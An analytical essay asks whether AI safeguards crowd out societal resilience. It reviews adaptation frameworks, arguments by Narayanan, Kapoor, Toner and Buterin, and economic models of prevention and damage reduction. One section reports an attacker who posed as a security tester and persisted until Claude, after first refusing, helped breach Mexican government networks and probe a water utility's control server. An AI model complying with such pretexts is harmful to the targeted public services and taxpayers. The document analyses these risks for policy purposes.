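# Does Investment in AI Safeguards Crowd Out Societal Resilience?

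## Safeguards, resilience and what crowding out would mean

AI models can help people do harm, for instance by writing malicious software or explaining a dangerous laboratory procedure. Safeguards are controls on a model, or on access to it, that make such use less likely. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, or restrict a release to selected customers. Societal resilience measures work outside the model and reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once people have it. For example, a water utility can separate its office computers from the machines that run its pumps, and a maker of synthetic DNA can check what its customers order.

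Few people object to having both safeguards and resilience, but they disagree about whether effort on safeguards reduces effort on resilience. Advocates of defensive acceleration, which aims to advance protective technologies faster than harmful ones, often suspect that it does, because a society that counts on AI companies to block misuse may put off preparing for the misuse that gets through. Better safeguards would then have a hidden downside, but if the suspicion is wrong, weakening them would only make attacks easier without improving resilience.

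### One attack, from request to recovery

In late December 2025 an unknown attacker began using commercial AI models against Mexican government networks. The attacker relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude and also used OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, later found the attacker's conversations with Claude and reconstructed the campaign.

According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker posed as a legitimate security tester. Claude at first warned of malicious intent and objected to instructions to hide traces of the work. The attacker kept trying other approaches until Claude cooperated, though it still refused some later demands.

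After that, the attacker used the model for much of the work. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* cites Gambit's count of more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,300 commands on the victims' machines. The attacker also used OpenAI's models to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its policies. Both accounts may be right, since a request to sort server data can look harmless on its own.

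Both companies banned the accounts, apparently after Gambit had alerted them, but the attacker had already stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker got into several of the victim organisations by manual methods. Claude could not have prevented those break-ins by refusing to help.

One of the victims was Monterrey's water and drainage utility. *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from that intrusion, which were examined by Dragos, a firm that sells security for industrial control systems. By January 2026 the attacker was inside the utility's office network and had Claude survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the systems that monitor and control the utility's equipment. It identified the server as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier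 interest in such systems. A single password protected the server's login page. Claude compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

Here a resilience measure, though a weak one, held after the safeguards had failed. Other measures could have taken effect earlier. Gambit concluded that standard practices would have prevented the campaign: patching software, changing credentials regularly, dividing networks into separate segments and monitoring individual machines. Dragos adds that such barriers will sometimes fail too, so operators also need to be able to see an intruder moving inside the control network. Both firms profit from demand for defences, and Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so their advice deserves some discount. The failed password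 attack is stronger evidence because the scripts behind it survive.

Less is publicly known about recovery than about any other stage. Mexico's electoral institute said that it had found no breach and had strengthened its security anyway. The state of Jalisco denied that attackers had got into its systems, and the Monterrey utility did not immediately comment. Anthropic said that it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude, so the attack fed back into safeguards. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents also logged the attack in *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), a public record from which other operators can learn.

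### The framework of capability modification and adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to the damage it causes into five steps. First, someone develops a capability. Second, it diffuses, meaning that it becomes available to users. Third, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. Fourth, an initial harm follows, such as an intruder gaining access to a network. Fifth, that harm has a wider impact, such as loss of life, financial loss or damage to national security.

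Interventions on development and diffusion modify capabilities. A company can leave a dangerous ability out of a model, train the model to refuse, offer the model only through its own service, or remove customers who break the rules. This category is slightly broader than safeguards because it includes deciding never to build the system.

Adaptation takes as fixed which capabilities exist and who has them, and reduces the expected harm from there. Bernardi and colleagues sort it by the step at which it acts, and illustrate it with spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients:

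- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Companies can keep staff contact details out of criminals' reach, and governments can make punishment a credible threat.
- **Defence** lowers the chance that the misuse succeeds. Companies can train staff to spot suspicious messages and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that explains the framework for general readers, suggests insurance or compensation for people who lose money.

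Under this scheme, Claude's refusals and the account bans in the Mexican campaign count as capability modification. A credible threat of prosecution would have counted as avoidance. The password on the Monterrey server counts as defence. If the attacker had guessed the password, running the pumps by hand or bringing in water from elsewhere would have counted as remedy.

A society keeps these measures up to date by repeating a three-step cycle. It identifies and assesses the risks that AI creates or worsens. It looks for possible responses and compares them. Then it puts the chosen ones into practice and measures whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for the capacity to carry out this cycle. A country with excellent firewalls could therefore still lack resilience in their sense if nobody there would notice a new kind of attack in time to respond.

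Much of the worry about crowding out stems from an observation in a 2024 paper that work on the risks of relatively modest AI systems put a lot of effort into adaptation, while work on more advanced AI concentrated mainly on modifying capabilities. This was a general description of the field, without a count of projects or money, but more recent work suggests that the pattern has lasted. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI write that governance of the most capable AI "often centres on" the individual model. They call for societal resilience as a complement to controls on models, the systems built on them and the companies behind them. Neither paper argues that safeguards caused the neglect of adaptation.

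### The state of resilience in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts produce with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, treats resilience as one of several layers. Its November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts resilience last, after model training, controls on deployed products and monitoring of use. A last layer matters because, according to the update, attackers who had ten attempts could still get past the safeguards on major models released up to July 2025 about half the time.

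In the full report, which followed in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and other harms from general-purpose AI. This is broader than a capacity to run the cycle of adaptation, because it also includes existing protections. In a cyberattack, a second login check helps an organisation resist, backup systems that keep essential services running help it absorb the damage, and offline copies of data let it recover. Reporting the incident helps it and others adapt. The same functions apply to a biological attack, where measures range from screening DNA orders to quarantines and vaccine stockpiles.

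Bengio and colleagues judge current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, for example, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms from AI. This makes it difficult to say how much resilience a society needs, and claiming that safeguards have pushed spending below the right level requires knowing roughly what that level is.

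They also explain why investment stays low. The benefits of resilience spread across a whole society, so each organisation has reason to spend too little. AI developers bear only part of the harm their products might do, and have limited incentive and ability to pay for protection elsewhere. Bernardi and colleagues also cite poor shared understanding of which measures work, weak institutions and the difficulty of international coordination as obstacles. They point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. All of these causes would exist even if no AI model had safeguards.

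### Crowding out as a claim about causes

Crowding out occurs when spending or effort on one measure causes people to put less into another than they otherwise would have. Safeguards crowd out resilience if resilience would have been higher had society invested less in safeguards. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, and a low level of resilience does not by itself show that safeguards are the cause.

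Even a real reduction in resilience spending may be harmless. Suppose a water utility would need to spend $10 million on protecting its control systems if AI models had no safeguards, and would spend exactly that. Developers then add safeguards, attacks become rarer, and the utility cuts its spending to $7 million. If its need has also dropped to $7 million, the cut is justified substitution. If the need has dropped only to $9 million, the cut leaves a gap of $2 million and is harmful displacement. Now suppose the utility would have spent $7 million with or without safeguards. Then safeguards have crowded out nothing, and by lowering the need from $10 million to $9 million, they have reduced the utility's shortfall from $3 million to $2 million.

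Shares of spending cannot distinguish between these cases. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adapting to a changed climate, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. That figure does not show whether money withheld from wind farms would have gone to flood defences instead.

Trends can also mislead. Growing alarm about AI might raise spending on both safeguards and resilience, hiding the fact that resilience spending would have grown faster without the safeguards. Better evidence comes from cases where safeguards change for reasons unrelated to the demand for resilience, or from experiments that tell only some participants about safeguards. Records in which decision-makers give their reasons also help.

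The Monterrey attack shows how demanding the test is. If Claude had refused nothing, the utility probably still would not have put more than a single password in front of its control systems. Dragos found that the attacker exploited familiar weaknesses, of a kind that organisations neglected long before AI models had safeguards. But one utility is weak evidence about utilities in general, and weaker still about governments and funders, who might respond to safeguards quite differently.

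Displacement could happen through six channels, and each calls for evidence of its own.

| Channel | How displacement would happen | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced care | People who believe that AI models block attacks take fewer precautions. | Operators who learn of stronger safeguards cut their precautions by more than the fall in risk warrants. | Precautions stay the same, or fall only in line with the risk. |
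| Attention and public support | Safeguards make the problem seem solved, and support for preparedness drops. | People whom researchers randomly assign to read about safeguards become less willing to fund preparedness. | Their support holds steady or rises. |
| Political choice | Governments regulate a few AI companies in place of funding protection at thousands of organisations. | Officials drop a preparedness programme and cite new rules on models as the reason. | Governments neglected preparedness just as much before such rules existed, or adopt both together. |
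| Budgets | Safeguards and resilience compete for the same money or the same scarce experts. | A funder moves grants or staff from resilience to safeguards. | The money comes from separate sources, so a cut to safeguards would free none for resilience. |
| Access to models | Refusals and restricted releases keep useful capabilities from defenders. | Defenders lose time, or fail at legitimate work, because they cannot use a model. | Vetted defenders get capable models before attackers do. |
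| Incentives between firms | A firm leaves protection to another firm that already pays for it. | Firms that remain exposed spend less once AI developers commit to more. | Laws, insurers or customers hold each firm to its own standard. |

Reduced care and incentives between firms may look alike from the outside, because in both cases a manager does not buy better protection. Accurate information might help a manager who underestimates the danger, but one who expects an AI company to bear the cost may have judged the danger correctly and would need a different incentive.

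Incentives between firms can also work in the opposite direction, if AI developers relax their safeguards because governments or utilities are paying to limit the damage. A channel can also increase resilience. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a model available to gradually larger groups, because it gives society more time to adapt. If defenders used that time to adapt, restricting access would raise resilience, making safeguards and resilience complements for at least as long as the restriction lasted.

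## The argument that relying on model controls weakens resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case that controls on AI models weaken resilience. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risk, and they want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit powerful AI capabilities to a few actors. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, hold partly similar views for different reasons.

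Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safeguards cannot stop determined attackers, because a model often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
2. Restricting access does not solve this for long, because dangerous capabilities become cheaper and spread.
3. Societies will therefore meet AI-assisted attacks with whatever defences they have outside the model.
4. Reliance on safeguards and restrictions leads people to neglect those outside defences.

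Someone can agree that safeguards sometimes fail and capabilities spread, and therefore want much more resilience, without believing that safeguards cause the neglect of resilience. The crowding-out claim first appears in step 4, and most of the supporting argument is about the earlier steps.

### Why safeguards leak

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An attacker scans social media for personal details, picks out employees of a large company, writes each of them a tailored email and then uses the passwords some of them give away. Only the attacker's own code connects these steps, so a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. Developers therefore cannot make the model refuse fraudsters without also denying honest marketers a useful tool.

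A model could judge better if it knew more about its user, for instance by reading the user's personal data. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would break the basic computer security rule of giving each system only the access it needs, and would create a new store of data to steal. They would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training, all of which people developed to counter human fraudsters.

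The Mexican campaign partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's models sorted the stolen data, but Claude recognised malicious intent at the start. Developers can also monitor whole conversations and accounts, where steps that look harmless individually may look suspicious together. The phishing example therefore doesn't seem enough to show that this weakness is inherent in models and unlikely ever to be fixable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that training models to refuse hinders casual attackers. The argument requires only that some misuse will get through, which few people on either side dispute.

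### Why restrictions expire

If safeguards let some misuse through, a government might try to keep dangerous models away from most people. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why this gets harder every year. She distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any moment, from policies that target a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid.

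Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it and a government can watch them. But once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls steeply. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Terrorists and criminals need only a model that is good enough for the attack, and that threshold stays the same while the price of reaching it falls.

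She offers a comparison with nuclear weapons. If the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking, inspectors could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become both more invasive and less effective. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, shows the same problem on a small scale. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

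How long a restriction on a model stays effective depends on whom it is meant to stop. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that by 30 April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had found a second developer's model to be about as capable. That model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed the same 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts. But a rival developer can restrict its model too, so the second model's existence did not by itself give attackers the capability.

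Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, are a better measure of that. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that these models trail the frontier by six to nine months. Buterin allows about five years for a capability to move from a supercomputer to a laptop. These figures are compatible because an attacker can run a model on a few rented servers before its capabilities are available on a laptop.

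Attackers can also gain capability without a better model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of someone combining an existing model with sensitive biological data. Controls on the model do little about the data, but checks on the physical supply chain would still apply.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and wants societies to use it to prepare. Many defenders of open-source AI conclude that restrictions are pointless and go no further, which she thinks does nothing about the original danger.

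Toner suggests that governments could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and that software companies could build new AI abilities into common defensive products before attackers have them. Her examples of defenses against biological attacks include DNA synthesis screening, better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccine production that can expand quickly. She presents these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

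Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide availability, for example by keeping a new model private, since comparable open models appear only months or years later. Researchers can also spot a dangerous capability earlier, for example through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people make progress towards a biological weapon. She therefore favours limited, targeted restriction but rejects plans to withhold a fixed capability indefinitely.

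Model controls could crowd out resilience if they lead people to prepare more slowly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that hospitals need 24 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and the capability behind it will spread in 9. They will be exposed for 15 months. If a restriction delays the spread by 6 months, the exposure falls to 9. But if the hospitals relax when they hear about the restriction and finish preparing 8 months later than they otherwise would have, they are exposed for 17 months. That is two months longer than with no restriction, because the restriction delayed their preparations by more than it delayed the spread.

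Toner objects to long-term nonproliferation because she thinks it would fail and would damage freedom in the process. Her objection does not depend on restrictions making people complacent, and she does not claim that they do.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim about nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner. They make three charges against nonproliferation, which are easy to confuse because they appear close together in the essay.

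The essay argues that nonproliferation "directs attention away from more robust defenses" at the places where attacks land. It gives this crowding-out claim one sentence and does not name a government, company or funder whose attention was diverted.

**It creates single points of failure.** A society that relies on restricting access to models is vulnerable if someone leaks a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), if alignment techniques fail, or if an adversary learns to train its own models. Restrictions also leave fewer models on the market, so more products depend on the same ones and share their flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They add that under such restrictions, only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

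None of this requires anyone to have moved money or attention away from resilience. A market with three suppliers is fragile even if every hospital spends generously on security. The point about leaked weights is a bit different. A model's safeguards are a single point of failure only if there are no other defenses, and adding refusals to a model does not remove the password from a water utility's server. Anyone who argues that safeguards make society fragile because they can fail has to assume that the other defenses are missing, and then explain why.

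**It lowers resilience overall.** Narayanan and Kapoor believe that, "with limited exceptions", safety measures based on nonproliferation reduce resilience and make AI risks worse in the long run. The reason they give there concerns the design of AI systems. A developer who wants a chatbot to judge whether a request is malicious may give it the user's search history and let it decide for itself. The chatbot then has more data and more autonomy, which would make it more dangerous if it behaved badly. This may be a good reason to avoid such designs, but it is unrelated to how much a city spends on backup pumps.

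The argument also depends on how resilience is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor count open model releases, wide access to AI for defenders and competition among developers as ways to promote resilience. If open release is itself a form of resilience, banning it lowers resilience by definition. If resilience covers only steps outside the model, a ban might lower it by depriving a small security firm of a useful tool, or raise it by giving a hospital another six months to patch its systems.

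They also define nonproliferation broadly. It includes export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, but they also call it a "mindset" that can shape technical work. Their examples include making a model "forget" knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, limiting how other developers can retrain it, and trusting a model's centrally trained safety policy over users' judgement.

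The last of these nearly describes an ordinary refusal. But the essay also says it is not against model alignment, so it is unclear whether a refusal to write malware belongs among the "limited exceptions". This matters for crowding out because a licensing law takes up legislators' time and may need a new agency, using resources that could have gone to preparedness. A filter that a company builds with its own staff takes nothing directly from a public budget, though it might still make officials feel that someone else has dealt with the problem.

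### Defensive acceleration

Buterin starts from technology more than from regulation. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* set out defensive acceleration, or d/acc, at a time when people who wanted faster AI progress and people who feared it barely spoke to each other. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him about the essay, both camps praised it. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, similarly read it as a synthesis of ideas that people often see as conflicting, and as more than a call to stop or speed up.

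The programme has two main parts. One is differential development, which means that because technologies arrive at different speeds, people can choose to speed up those that protect more than they harm. Buterin looks for them in four areas: biology, the physical world, computer security and information. In 2025 he illustrated the biological part with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices can detect the new virus within days. About 60% of people follow simple advice on masks and staying home. Because the filters have already cut transmission, this is enough to end the outbreak, without anyone having had to stop the virus from appearing.

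Buterin also argues that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects a period of conflict that ends with the strongest party in control, or with someone who takes permanent power by offering protection. He distrusts safety plans that depend on a central authority, because the authority itself may be wrong. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

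Neither part of the argument depends on crowding out. Even if safeguards on AI models had no effect on anyone's budget, air filters would still be worth having and concentrated power would still be worth avoiding.

D/acc does not require people to give up controls either. Buterin found the criticism of the 2023 essay from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies will take too long, so governments must also slow down dangerous ones. In his 2025 essay, he accepted that this argument needed an answer and offered two responses.

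His first preference is legal liability. He would place it mainly on users, since they decide what an AI system does, but he also finds it reasonable to extend it to developers and to companies that offer models as a service. These businesses have the money to pay for large harms and a lot of influence over how safe a model is, so liability would give them a reason to keep up their safeguards. He also suggests making owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment in a catastrophic attack. A utility with a poorly protected pump station would then have a financial reason to fix it, so this regulation should increase resilience.

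If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and withholding the signatures would stop all the chips at once. This would be far more drastic than a refusal or a filter. He calls both proposals temporary stopgaps, and thinks that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. If so, the value of a pause depends almost entirely on whether it leaves people alarmed or reassured.

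### The case for stronger controls

Toner wrote her essay largely in answer to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. By her account, the paper proposes a nonproliferation regime in which governments would track advanced chips to limit their spread, companies would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and developers would build safeguards into the models themselves. The regime is meant to keep catastrophic capabilities from malicious actors such as terrorists, and the paper deals with rivalry between great powers separately.

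Safeguards and weight security depend on each other, because a thief who takes the weights can remove the safeguards, and guarding the weights achieves little if the public version of the model answers every question. Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the regime. She agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would try, that societies are not ready, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. With stakes this high, a control that works for only two years could still be very valuable.

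Some attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against, which strengthens the case. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names biological attack as the most concrete catastrophic risk. AI could contribute just by lowering the skill needed to design and make a pathogen, even if it never acted on its own. Programmers can often fix a known software flaw and send the fix to every user, but protecting people from a new pathogen requires developing a vaccine and then distributing it.

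Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information is not enough for an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. Societies can obstruct all three whether or not AI is involved. This is a fair reply as long as the physical obstacles hold, but it does not show that it is safe to remove lack of knowledge as an obstacle, especially while the others are incomplete.

The history of computer security partly supports this argument. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. But flaws must also be fixed, and according to the Stimson Center article, organisations already struggle to patch the ones they hear about. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools,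 hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. If attackers and defenders find the same flaw on the same day, a software company may fix it before attackers exploit it, but a small hospital probably will not.

Restrictions may also stop ordinary attackers even when they fail against the best. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an experiment in which a model recovered nine out of nine known software bugs with tools that experts had built around it, and none when it worked alone. The paper treats this as evidence that restricting the model misses much of what makes an AI system dangerous. Building the tools took months and rare skills, however, so the paper also considers the opposite reading, that an average attacker without access to the strongest models would have found nothing. Both readings can be right, in which case restrictions would reduce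 the number of attackers, but other defences would be needed against the most skilled ones.

Speed is a more serious problem for advocates of resilience, because a rule for five AI companies can be put into effect much faster than thousands of utilities and clinics can change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan say that their case on misuse does not depend on AI spreading slowly through the economy, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. But a defender usually does have to wait, and Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay argues that organisations take years or decades to change, which suggests that resilience will arrive late. *Small models, big threats* (2026), which discusses the dangers of AI that runs on modest hardware, also calls finding and fixing critical weak points a formidable challenge that needs coordination across many sectors.

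In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises the "normal technology" essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. If AI systems learn to build better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could appear faster than laws and institutions can respond. Thompson cites a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees a 60% chance that AI systems will be able to build better ones by 2028.

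Kapoor and Narayanan quote Thompson as saying he can understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal, with "extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They read him as supporting such measures but note that he leaves the details vague. They worry that the government would act before there is clear evidence of harm, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and bypass normal lawmaking. However, they think voluntary evaluations before a model's release could give defenders time, and that restricted access might help in the short run.

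Toner concedes that her plan could fail against even a single threat if the buffer is short or the necessary changes are slow. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks it is better to focus on using the available time well than on restricting access.

Resilience may also fail against AI systems that resist human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hardened infrastructure to protect against a misbehaving AI much as it protects against a human attacker. Buterin similarly argues that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, and that d/acc prepares for each. But even a well-prepared society may be unable to hold off a system that is smarter than its defenders. Toner says that people have a lot of experience with the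 misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against such machines. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend such measures cautiously, with readiness to change course.

One can also believe that controls will fail without believing that resilience will succeed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that it is currently impossible to keep people from the insights AI can offer, because safeguards are brittle, open models are close behind the leading ones, and no country controls what others release. It adds that no one has found a satisfactory response to this problem.

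These objections give reasons to keep controls even if they displace some resilience work, but they do not show that controls displace none. Some papers support doing both. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with open-weight models, says that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worry about AI that automates AI research. They propose that the US government define thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a company crossed one, the government would consider steps to move resources from the riskiest research to resilience, safety research and wider use of existing AI. If adopted, this rule could make tighter control of AI development a source of more resources for resilience.

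### A causal claim without measurements

The Stimson Center article makes the crowding-out claim most directly. It warns that concentrating on keeping advanced models from bad actors "may divert political and financial resources" from better infrastructure, patching and resilience. Its main evidence is that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The proposed cut is evidence of neglect, but the article does not cite an official who justified it by pointing to restrictions on AI models, or show that the money would go to enforcing them.

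Some of the article's other examples fit the claim poorly. The June 2026 executive order that set up federal screening of new models also directed agencies, though only vaguely, to prioritise cybersecurity and expand access to AI security tools. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it also donated money and model usage for cyber defence. The government and the company might have done more for resilience without these controls, but the article offers no comparison to test this.

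Narayanan and Kapoor offer no measurement either, which is less surprising because they describe their essay as stating a worldview. They do not report how much time legislators spent on models, what funders gave up, or whether any operator took fewer precautions. Some of their points count against crowding out. They cite long-standing complaints, older than safeguards on AI models, that governments spend far too little on risks such as pandemics. They would welcome it if fear of AI misuse led governments to fix such weaknesses, in which case alarm about models would increase spending on resilience. In 2026 they attributed much of the neglect to governments' trouble with ordinary policymaking, which is unrelated to safeguards.

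Toner's more hopeful view has a similar gap. She gives good reasons to think that adaptation buffers exist and lists what governments and companies could do with them, but she gives no example of defenders using the time well after someone restricted a model. Testing whether her hope or Narayanan and Kapoor's fear is closer to the truth would require comparing how quickly hospitals, utilities and software companies prepared when developers held a capability back with how quickly similar organisations prepared when developers released it.

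## When prevention and damage reduction replace or support each other

Whether a cut in resilience spending is justified depends on how much safeguards reduce the need for resilience. Economists have studied similar problems for floods, wars and climate change since the 1970s, and their results are useful here.

### Dikes and stockpiles

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of dealing with a possible loss besides buying insurance. People can spend money on prevention, which makes the loss less likely, or on damage reduction, which makes it smaller. Ehrlich and Becker called these self-protection and self-insurance.

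*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the distinction to whole countries and illustrates it with an island that floods. Without dikes, the island floods every other year. Dikes 6 feet tall reduce this to once every 6 years, and dikes 15 feet tall to once every 11. Every flood does the same damage whatever the height of the dikes, so the dikes are pure prevention. The islanders can also store food in dry years, which doesn't prevent floods but makes flood years easier to bear.

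By making floods rarer, the dikes also reduce how much food the island must put away each dry year. To have 100 pounds ready for a flood, an island that floods every other year must put away 100 pounds each dry year. An island that floods every 6 years needs to put away only 20 pounds, and one that floods every 11 years only 10.

Safeguards mostly prevent harm, while resilience measures can either prevent it or reduce the damage. Backup pumps reduce the damage from an attack on a water utility, but a password on the utility's server lowers the chance that the attack succeeds. The distinction matters little to a planner who cares only about the expected loss, because halving the chance of a loss and halving its size both halve the expected loss.

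### How much resilience spending should fall

Suppose a single planner pays for both safeguards, *s*, and resilience, *r*. Without either, society expects to lose 1,000, in the same units as the spending. The planner wants to keep the total of losses and spending as low as possible:

total cost = 1000 / ((1 + *s*)(1 + *r*)) + *s* + *r*

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI. The fraction is the expected loss that remains. Spending 1 on safeguards halves the expected loss and spending 9 cuts it to a tenth, so each extra unit achieves less than the one before. Spending on resilience works the same way.

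The two terms multiply because an attack has to get past both measures. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses the same form for extinction risk, multiplying the chance that a catastrophe begins, the chance that it then becomes global, and the chance that it then kills everyone.

The planner should add resilience until the last unit saves exactly what it costs. Setting the saving, 1000 / ((1 + *s*)(1 + *r*)²), equal to 1 gives

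best *r* = √(1000 / (1 + *s*)) − 1

With no safeguards, the best *r* is 30.6, the remaining loss is 31.6 and the total cost is 62.2. With *s* = 9, the best *r* is 9, the remaining loss is 10 and the total cost is 28. Safeguards have crowded out about 70% of resilience spending, and the planner was right to allow this because society is much better off.

This happens because safeguards reduce the value of each extra unit of resilience. If *r* is already 9, one more unit saves 9.1 without safeguards but only 0.9 when *s* is 9, which is less than the unit costs. The two measures are therefore substitutes in this example.

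The effect also runs the other way, a theme of the debate about climate policy, where mitigation means cutting the emissions that warm the planet and adaptation means limiting the damage from the warming that still happens. Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, treat climate change as an endogenous risk, one that depends partly on what people do about it. They stress that private adaptation changes the costs and benefits of public mitigation, and that policymakers who overlook this can undermine their own programmes. Drawing on their work, the IPCC's *Adaptation and Mitigation Costs and the Linkages between Them* warns that overlooking it is likely to make mitigation cost more than necessary.

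The same mistake is possible with AI. If households and companies had already spent 30.6 on resilience, the best *s* would be only 4.6. A planner who overlooked that spending would also spend 30.6 on safeguards, paying an extra 26 to reduce the expected loss by less than 5.

A planner who can set both measures should still use both, since the cheapest combination is 9 of each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise recommend spreading a large budget across all the layers of defence, because the easy improvements in any one layer run out. They would compare layers by how many times the same money could halve the chance of a danger getting through. For example, little could keep a large asteroid impact from becoming a global catastrophe, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

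They also say they left out interactions between layers, such as pandemic traffic restrictions that slow research on a treatment. If safeguards made people complacent, that would be another. Their argument for investing in every layer therefore does not settle whether one layer can weaken another.

### Two meanings of "complement"

Climate researchers have disagreed for years about whether mitigation and adaptation are substitutes or complements, partly because they use the words differently. *Using markets to adapt to climate change* (*Science*, 2026) calls adaptation "a necessary complement to mitigation", because climate change will keep harming people for generations even if emissions fall quickly. In *Adaptation and mitigation* (2005), the economist Richard Tol calls them "policy substitutes", because both reduce the impacts of climate change.

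Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013) explain how both views can be right in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* In everyday use, two measures are complements if it is usually best to have both, and to do more of both when the danger is greater. Economists use a stricter test, under which two measures are complements only if it would be best to do more of one when the other becomes cheaper and is used more.

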